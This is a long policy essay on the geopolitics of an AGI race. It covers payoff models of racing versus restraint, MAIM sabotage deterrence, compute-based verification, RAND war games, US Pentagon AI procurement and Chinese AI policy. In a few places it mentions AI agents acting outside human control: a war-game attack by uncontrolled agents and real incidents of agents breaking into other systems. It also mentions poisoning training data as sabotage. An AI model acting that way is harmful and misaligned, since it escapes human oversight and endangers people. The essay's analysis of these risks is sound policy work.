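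In November 2025, Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. That forecast depends heavily on his definition of AGI, which requires a single system to exceed human cognitive abilities in all areas, not just match them in most. A system that excelled at software, physics and weapons design but was poor at resolving family disputes would not meet this definition, yet it could still change the balance of power.

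His article's examples of machines outperforming people in specific tasks were chess and Go, but general-purpose models have since advanced quickly on unfamiliar puzzles and long software tasks. This progress weakens the broader impression his article gives. It doesn't contradict his forecast as he defined it, and agents have still failed at open-ended research. But a system that doesn't exceed people in every area might still be good enough at hacking or weapons research to give its owner a large military lead.

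## Does fear of a rival make it rational to race for AGI?

A government could start racing for AGI without proof that AGI would be decisive, because suspecting that a rival is about to build it first may be enough. Whether racing is rational depends mainly on how dangerous the race is, how bad losing would be, and whether the rival would hold back if the government did.

### The security dilemma

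In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis traced the security dilemma to the fact that rivals often can't tell whether a state is arming to defend or to attack, so they assume the worst. A state that expects its rival to be stronger next year also has a reason to strike now.

AI makes these intentions especially hard to judge. From outside, a data centre training a model to repair its own country's networks looks the same as one training a model to break into another country's. In the 2025 volume on the AGI race from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that rivals have nothing like missiles to count, because most AI progress happens in private code, data and computing clusters. Companies also do much of the leading work, on timetables that may not suit their governments, so a foreign government could mistake one firm's rush to launch a product for a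 national push for AGI.

### A race between two states

Suppose that two states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Racing means skipping safety work to go faster. Winning alone is worth 1, sharing the benefits 0.5, losing 0, and a catastrophe −1 to both. (The figures are invented.)

If both hold back, they share the benefits safely and get 0.5 each. If one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *s*. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is *r*, and otherwise each is equally likely to win, which is worth 0.5 on average. The expected values are:

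- racing alone: (1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × (−1) = 1 − 2*s*
- holding back while the other races: (1 − *s*) × 0 + *s* × (−1) = −*s*
- racing when the other also races: (1 − *r*) × 0.5 + *r* × (−1) = 0.5 − 1.5*r*

The table compares a lower-risk race, where *s* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3, with a higher-risk one, where *s* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5. Each number in the table is what a state can expect from its own choice.

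| Own choice | Lower risk, rival holds back | Lower risk, rival races | Higher risk, rival holds back | Higher risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Race | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.25 |

At the lower risk, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gets 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it would have had if both had held back.

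At the higher risk, a state does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but it still does slightly better by racing if it expects the rival to race. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which either both states hold back or both race. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other.

The states want the same things in both games. Only the risk is different, and the first game turns into the second when *s* rises above 0.25. Nobody can measure the risk of an AGI catastrophe that precisely, so which game governments are playing depends on their beliefs about it. Suppose one government thinks *s* is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.3. The first will race, and the second, if it understands this, will race too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint. Mutual restraint therefore requires both governments to believe that the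 danger is high, and each to know that the other believes it.

A government that fears losing needs much more assurance that its rival will hold back. In the higher-risk game, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, with a payoff of −1 instead of 0, that probability would have to be above five-sixths. A frightened government can therefore prefer mutual restraint and still race.

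Setting the value of catastrophe at −1 also favours racing, since it makes a disaster for both states only as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe counted as −100, racing alone would beat mutual restraint only when *s* was below about 0.5 per cent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk above ten per cent. They compare this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

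### What happens when the race lasts for years

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same two games with a slightly different model. In this model, a careful state still has some chance, *x*, of beating a faster rival. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and reckless development does harm *c* to both states. A state does better by racing against a careful rival if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

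Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a careful state has a 30 per cent chance of beating a racer. Racing then adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 to a state's expected benefits. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the added danger reduces those benefits by less than 12, and in a coordination game if it reduces them by more.

In this model one reckless state creates all the danger, so a second racer adds none and racing is always the best reply to a racer. That would change if a second racer made the race much more dangerous. In the earlier game, with *s* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, a state facing a racer would get −0.2 by standing aside and −0.25 by racing. Each state would then want to race only if the other stood aside, so each would have a reason to appear certain to race. This is the game of chicken, and it can go badly wrong if each state misjudges the other.

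Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, what the states earn in the meantime matters more. That makes restraint easier if careful development pays better than racing, and harder if racing brings in more sales and investment. States could also agree that if either cheats, both will race from then on. But this threat works only if they can detect cheating, and it is much weaker if a short burst of cheating could produce AGI. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies and that both states see the same risks, so their model probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

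Abraham and colleagues describe Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) as examining how competing teams' skill, hostility to one another and uncertainty affect their safety precautions, and so the chance of disaster. They object that it leaves out why the teams invest in AI at all.

The number of competitors and what they know about one another could matter. If a state is 90 per cent sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and the rivals act independently, it can be only 59 per cent sure that all of them will. More information can also make a race more reckless. A laboratory that knows its nearest rival is a year behind can spend three months on safety tests and still keep its lead. If it learns that the rival is only two weeks behind, it could lose the lead by running the same tests. Information about a rival's safeguards is more reassuring, because it shows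 that holding back is less likely to mean losing.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quicker race could be safer if governments could follow one another's progress through published test results and the size of training runs. AGI might then forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. States could keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing such forecasts.

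In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, treats speed itself as the danger. He points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change. His evidence shows that competitors can be tempted to cut safety work even when they say they care about it. But it comes from companies competing for customers, so it does not show how states would behave or how much the chance of a catastrophe rises.

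He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before people can stop them. The name comes from the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Faster forecasting would not help much if leaders had no time to read the forecasts.

Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which a race discourages. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides its own. James Fearon, another contributor, also doubts the forecasts, because leaders would have so little real data on wars to test them against. Two governments that trusted the same bad forecast might avoid misunderstanding each other but could still make the same mistake.

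### How much is winning worth?

If Fearon's main argument is right, the race is less urgent. Like Weisiger, he expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, so a nuclear-armed state could lose the race and still be too dangerous to invade. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He thinks a nuclear crisis is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win.

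If Fearon is right, the gap between winning and losing is smaller than in the first game. Suppose winning is worth 0.7 and losing 0.3. With *s* = 0.2, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 from mutual restraint. The same risk that produced a prisoner's dilemma in the first game now produces a coordination game. This argument is less reassuring for a country without nuclear weapons or a reliable protector. Fearon also thinks the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize territory that matters less to its opponent.

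RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) expects a long competition to spread AI through the economy, and argues that US security officials are wrong to imagine a sprint to a finish line. In a long competition, a country that developed the technology second could still do well by using it better, as happened with tanks.

Leaders might race anyway if they thought the prize was bigger. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller shares the worry of RAND's earlier workshops that such beliefs could provoke an attack on a rival's AI programme. He describes three ways to avert one:

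- The rival can protect, hide or duplicate its facilities so that an attack would probably fail.
- It can threaten to retaliate, though this is less convincing against secret sabotage, because it may not know whom to punish.
- It can offer transparency or shared technology, so that leaving the programme alone looks better than attacking it.

The first two can make the security dilemma worse. A state that buries its data centres may want only to protect them, but its rival could conclude that the state is preparing a bid for dominance.

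### The Day After exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises explore how American officials might make these judgements. Participants play the US president's senior national security advisers and recommend how the president should respond to an AI crisis. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the centre has run hundreds of these simulations.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help. The players have to decide whether to believe each claim.

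The players' recommendations depended on their beliefs about the prize and the risk. Those who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. They all had the same scenario, so they could not determine from it alone which game they were in.

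A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how much can depend on identifying an attacker. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another report titled *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs that began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players considered the attack an act of war if China was behind it and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan, but if the attacker was an AI outside anyone's control, they wanted China's urgent help to shut down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

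The exercises show what experienced people find hard to decide, but they are weak evidence about what states would do. Each lasts only two hours. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. All the players acted as American advisers, so the exercise could not show how a Chinese team would have interpreted their moves.

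### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's fear can discourage a race as well as cause one. A state that built superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain power over its rivals. The three therefore expect other great powers to sabotage any such project, and a government that anticipated this would have less reason to start one. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

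A rival might proceed in stages:

1. It spies on the developers' messages, phones and facilities.
2. It secretly corrupts the training data or makes the chips fail more often, so that the model turns out badly.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's cooling system or power supply through computer networks.
4. It bombs the data centre or its power plant.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

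Defending against all this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still get at it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and leave ordinary AI services alone.

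In the lower-risk game, a lone racer has an expected payoff of 0.6. Suppose its rival has an even chance of stopping the project through sabotage, and the racer gets 0.3 if the project is stopped. The expected payoff of racing alone then falls to 0.45, and mutual restraint becomes the better choice. But this calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war.

That chance could be large. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state has to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, based on an estimate of how close a hidden project is to success. If it strikes too early, it may attack a harmless project, and if it waits too long, the superintelligence may already exist. Sabotage may also only delay the work, especially if the developers have kept copies elsewhere.

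Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. For the same reason, an innocent failure could be mistaken for sabotage. Sabotage that nobody notices also does little to deter the next project, because the victim doesn't know that anyone carried out a threat.

MAIM also conflicts with the first method Mueller suggests for preventing attacks, which is to protect AGI facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify these facilities, so that sabotage stays possible. A state could find it very hard to accept leaving its most valuable laboratories vulnerable.

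*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a simple one-round game. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. The threat of sabotage may therefore lead to repeated attacks instead of restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last indefinitely, and they hope it will push states to let others inspect their projects, which would reduce the need for spying and sabotage.

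### Restraint that rivals can check

A state's promise to hold back on AGI means little if its rivals can't check it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt for this reason, and because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would ban. Brundage thinks states could build an inspection system for the most advanced projects. He would start with standards that both the United States and China have reasons to accept. These standards would keep people in charge of AI, protect leading models from theft, and prevent models from helping people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

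Checking would rely mainly on computing power. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and ask what each had been doing. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If it can account for 8.5 million, only 500,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needed 2 million could not have taken place on those chips. (These figures are also invented.)

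A state could evade this method by renting chips abroad or hiding undeclared ones. A better algorithm might also cut the forbidden run to 400,000 chip-days, which would fit within the unexplained time. Brundage accepts that outside observation probably can't distinguish civilian from military computing. He suggests examining the software more closely and using chips that securely report some facts about a model without revealing the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the project followed the rules.

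States would also need to know the penalties for cheating. Those Brundage proposes include loss of access to advanced chips, trade restrictions and, in extreme cases, military threats by a group of states. He distinguishes such threats from a pre-emptive strike because the target would have broken a known rule. This would make the threats more predictable than MAIM, though a government accused of cheating might see little difference. Past arms control agreements also took years of research and negotiation, which is a serious problem if AGI could arrive within a few years.

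In their chapter of the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through special hardware or verifiable digital marks. Governments could give companies a reason to join by paying more for approved systems or keeping others out of valuable markets.

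A cartel might be easier to agree on than a ban, and it could stop a state from mistaking a harmless project for a military one. But it would not limit how powerful the military systems became. It would also be less useful for AGI than for a targeting program, because a state could immediately use a civilian AGI for military planning.

### Does racing without safeguards weaken the racer?

The other proposals mostly assume that a state gives something up by being careful. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that racing without safeguards weakens the state that does it. If he is right, a government could have a selfish reason to keep its safeguards even if its rival abandons them.

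Security against theft is the clearest example. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable foreign spies. If a state rushes ahead with poor security, its rival may steal the model it builds. Suppose that in the lower-risk game the rival has an even chance of stealing the winning model and so sharing the benefits. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 from mutual restraint.

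Testing can also protect the country that is racing. An army that put an unreliable AGI in charge of its supplies could lose a campaign even if its enemy had nothing as advanced. But while securing a model's code may delay its developers by days, a long series of tests could take months and mainly reduce a risk that falls on everyone. A government could therefore accept Abiri's argument and adopt the measures that protect its own lead, but still skip tests that would also protect its rival.

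## Are governments pursuing AGI for these reasons?

There is no clear public evidence that the United States or China has started a government programme to build AGI. The US government has ordered officials to study AGI, and its armed forces are buying general-purpose models from companies, some of which want to build AGI. China's published plans focus mainly on using AI across the economy and the armed forces, though some analysts think its leaders also want AGI.

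Officials use the word "race" for three activities that are easily confused: studying AGI, buying general-purpose models and trying to build AGI. A government studies AGI when it pays people to forecast it, assess its dangers or plan for a rival's success. It buys general-purpose models when it licenses existing products. A ministry could give every clerk a chatbot, but this would bring AGI closer only by adding a little to the supplier's income. A government is trying to build AGI only if it makes AGI a goal and commits money, computing power and staff to reaching it.

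A government can also make it easier for companies to build AGI while its own agencies only buy the results, and American policy comes closest to this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 federal measures for winning the AI race, mainly by speeding up innovation and building infrastructure, according to 1news.az's *Белый дом*, which summarizes a White House fact sheet.

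### The proposal for a new Manhattan Project

The clearest official proposal to build AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its November 2024 annual report, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as it is usually defined.

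The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that puts defence orders ahead of commercial ones. If a factory had too few electrical transformers for all its customers, for example, an AGI data centre would get its transformers first. The commission's version would have left more of the work to private companies than the original Manhattan Project, which built government-owned plants and a secret laboratory.

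The commission's reason was competition with China. Its recommendation shows that some official advisers accept the argument for getting AGI first, but the commission can't spend money or give orders. Critics objected that its report contained little evidence that China was running a similar programme.

President Trump has since used the same comparison for a different purpose. In his November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to speed up science by training models on federal research data, and 1news.az reports that the government has announced more than $5 billion for it. Some of that work might contribute to AGI, but a model that predicts how a new alloy will behave is narrow AI, even though it could be very valuable to a weapons laboratory.

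### A committee to study AGI

Congress took a more modest step in December 2025, when it required the defence secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The requirement is in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, and its members are to include the deputy heads of the armed services.

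The committee has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, including AI agents and chips modelled on the brain. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, work out how to defend against their use of it, and write a policy for adopting very advanced systems. It also has to consider how commanders could keep control of such systems and override them. Its report, which will have a public version, is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee ends on 31 December 2027.

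These duties amount to studying AGI and preparing to use it, but not building it. The act doesn't define AGI. In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, Kraus (2026) notes that an earlier version defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Without a definition, committee members could disagree about whether a current model already qualifies.

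It is unclear whether the Pentagon formed the committee on time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that it existed or had met, but the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required only quarterly meetings. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it might meet just three or four times before reporting, and that its busy members could leave the work to subordinates with narrower responsibilities.

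In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stress the committee's importance for competition with China, according to Banks' office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reports that he wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, examine China's security practices and investigate what sabotage of leading models might look like. The last request suggests that at least one lawmaker considers the kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe a practical concern.

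A House amendment of June 2026 would have gone a little further by making the Pentagon's digital chief responsible for preparing the department for AGI's effects on national security (House Rules Committee, 2026). This too concerns preparing for AGI, regardless of who builds it.

### What the Pentagon is buying

The Pentagon has put far more visible effort into using the models companies already sell. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", it cites Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI for prosperity and national security.

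Hegseth's main concern is delay. Basumallik and colleagues quote his strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means keeping a system's behaviour in line with what people want. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also promised to treat obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting as operational risks, and he set up a team that can waive requirements not set by law.

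According to AFCEA, the strategy starts with seven leading projects: Swarm Forge, Agent Network, Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents. GenAI.mil is a platform that gives military staff access to commercial models. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government and later added products from xAI and OpenAI. By April it had more than 1.2 million users. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's digital chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that up to 2 million people were using it each week, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before it opened.

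Much of this use has little to do with grand strategy. After staff cuts and during the conflict with Iran, the Pentagon deployed 100,000 agents built on GenAI.mil to reduce the extra workload. Collins recounts an official's story about a short-handed team that used the platform to write a report for Congress and called the result their best in five years. That is only the team's own opinion, but the story shows a common reason for buying these models. Staff have more paperwork than they can handle, and they don't need AGI to write reports faster.

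Agreements for classified work are more relevant to the strategic argument. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached such agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection, according to Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*. The Pentagon wants to use their technology for secret tasks that include planning operations and aiming weapons more precisely. Planners have found current models useful for drafting but unreliable at choosing between conflicting aims, so these agreements could improve staff work without providing an AI that can decide strategy.

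Anthropic was not on the list because of a dispute with the department over contract terms, which had become public in February. A presidential memorandum of 5 June then ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also directed them to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The government was using its buying power to set the terms on which it could use models, while leaving companies to decide what to build next.

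The evidence on funding supports the same conclusion. In Defense News' *Pentagon CTO says Defense Innovation Unit will remain independent* (2025), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he wanted to use capability that private industry had mostly paid for. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* gives the main figures from the Pentagon's 2026 budget request, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports a large contract for the department's data platform.

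| Amount | What it is for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $300 billion a year | Private investment in AI, by Michael's estimate in August 2025 | Defense News |
| $13.4 billion | The Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomy and AI, including drones and uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and underwater | MeriTalk |
| $200 million | The part of that request set aside specifically for AI and automation | MeriTalk |
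| $821 million | Integration work on the War Data Platform, ordered from Accenture Federal Services in July 2026 | ExecutiveGov |

At Michael's rate, private investors spend $200 million in about six hours. A programme to outdo the leading laboratories would need far more. The comparison isn't exact, since other parts of the budget also pay for AI and some military spending is secret. But the public figures fit a customer that adapts commercial technology and buys drones and data systems much better than they fit a rival to OpenAI.

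Hegseth's plan to give the department computing power on its own bases is harder to interpret. The department could use that computing power to train a large model, or to run existing models for a workforce of about 3 million, which also takes a great deal of computing. Evidence of a long training run, or of a team hired to carry one out, would help distinguish between these purposes.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

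On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official writing. The order gives the new term the same meaning that AI already has in US law (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, 2026), so it includes a program that predicts when an army truck needs new brakes.

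The term's meaning could change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's best systems. In the meantime, the Marine Corps has told its personnel that the term covers the same technologies as before and that the rules for buying and using them stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

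On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, but its programmes, contracts and partnerships continued as before. Stanley, who leads it, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

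A foreign intelligence analyst could easily read Stanley's sentence as announcing a superintelligence programme. The phrase "decisive military superiority" closely resembles what advocates of racing hope to get from superintelligence, and an analyst in Beijing has good reason to assume the worst. Even if only a name has changed, a rival could respond by starting a real programme, which is how a security dilemma begins.

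On the day of the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The companies are also supposed to make sure their models don't break into other systems, because AI agents had done so in several incidents.

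The accord has no legal force and doesn't limit how capable a model can be, so it neither commits the government to building AGI nor slows the companies that want to. Its signatories also differ from the Pentagon's list of suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing. Both companies had agreements for classified work, while Anthropic signed the accord but had no such agreement.

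In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump considers outpacing China and keeping AI's economic gains more important than addressing the public's worries.

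### Would slowing down be "unilateral disarmament"?

The most direct public dispute about the pace of AI development came in September 2026. On the 12th Amodei published an essay arguing that AI developers had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed calls for a slowdown to give researchers and regulators time to develop stronger safeguards. On the 23rd, hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in the United States, Stanley replied at a news event that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He accepted that AI had risks but said the United States had to maintain its dominance, according to MeriTalk.

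Stanley's objection works well against a pause that only American companies observe. If they stopped for a year and Chinese companies didn't, China could catch up or take the lead, and a cautious state has good reason to fear that, according to the models of a race. Trump makes a similar argument when he says that China would benefit from American restrictions.

Amodei, however, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else. Letting evaluators into a laboratory doesn't disarm it, and an agreement that also bound Chinese companies wouldn't be unilateral. Stanley's criticism applies most to industry coordination, which could easily include only American firms.

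"Disarmament" is also a misleading word for a slowdown in research. A country that disarms gives up weapons it has, while the Pentagon could keep every model it already uses, and its 2 million weekly users would still have GenAI.mil. The United States might lose part of its lead over China, but Stanley said at the same event that the American technology industry was ahead and would stay ahead. If the lead is as safe as he suggests, the country could slow down somewhat and still be ahead. His warning is much stronger if the lead is only a few weeks, but then his confidence is hard to justify.

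Amodei's position also has gaps. A global slowdown needs a way to check that every country is complying, and no government has built one yet. Officials may also share Lindsay's concern that safety rules could protect the largest companies. Senator Bernie Sanders went further. On the day Stanley spoke, he introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. He has also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause and a ban on superintelligence.

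### Oversight of the systems the Pentagon already has

By betting on speed, Hegseth assumes that the department can find and fix problems as it goes. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. By April the department had still not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan. The working council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

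The GAO also surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some projects were at an early stage and that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles.

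Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across the department. The staffing figures are firmer evidence. Pentagon officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation, although the department accepted the recommendation to address the shortage. These findings are relevant to Abiri's argument that a state can weaken itself by racing without safeguards. If the Pentagon can't say who will monitor a targeting tool after it goes into service, it is poorly prepared to supervise a system that can rewrite a campaign plan.

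### How the official reasons compare with the security case

American officials mostly give the second argument for AGI, rivalry with another state. It appears in the commission's proposal, the Pentagon's strategy, Banks's letter and Stanley's reply. But staying ahead of China in AI is a much broader goal than reaching AGI first. Michael's remark that "speed defines victory in the AI era", quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, was about how fast the department could adopt what industry produces. That fits RAND's picture of a long competition to spread AI better than it fits a race to reach AGI first.

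The other arguments are less prominent. Section 1535 requires the steering committee to plan defences against adversaries' AI. This resembles the argument about malicious use, but the law refers to adversaries of the United States and doesn't mention terrorists or criminals. Its questions about future commanders relate to strategic planning. The Pentagon wants large numbers of drones, but its budget request treats them as equipment to buy now. None of these documents presents very small machines as a reason to build AGI.

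### What China has published

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new kinds of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A hospital that gave its doctors an AI agent would help to meet the 2027 target even if the agent were no more capable than the previous year's. The policy also supports basic research and new model designs, but it sets no target for AGI.

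Chinese military documents call warfare "intelligentised" when AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as being on the horizon. In his report to the Communist Party's congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Neither text describes AGI as necessary for this kind of war.

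China's State Council had already called in its 2017 AI development plan for AI to give strong support to command decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, found that AlphaGo's victories had impressed Chinese military thinkers, who saw them as a sign of what AI could do for commanders. Some expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. The thinkers impressed by AlphaGo were making the comparison between Go and war that Aycock and Glenney rejected, but their belief could shape what an army buys even if it is mistaken.

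### Is China seeking AGI or putting applications first?

The case that China seeks AGI begins in April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often write "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. The following month, Beijing's city government used the phrase in a set of measures that counted large models as an example, which suggests the broader meaning. But the measures also encouraged work on brain-inspired systems and robots that learn through their bodies as new routes to general AI, which sounds more like AGI research.

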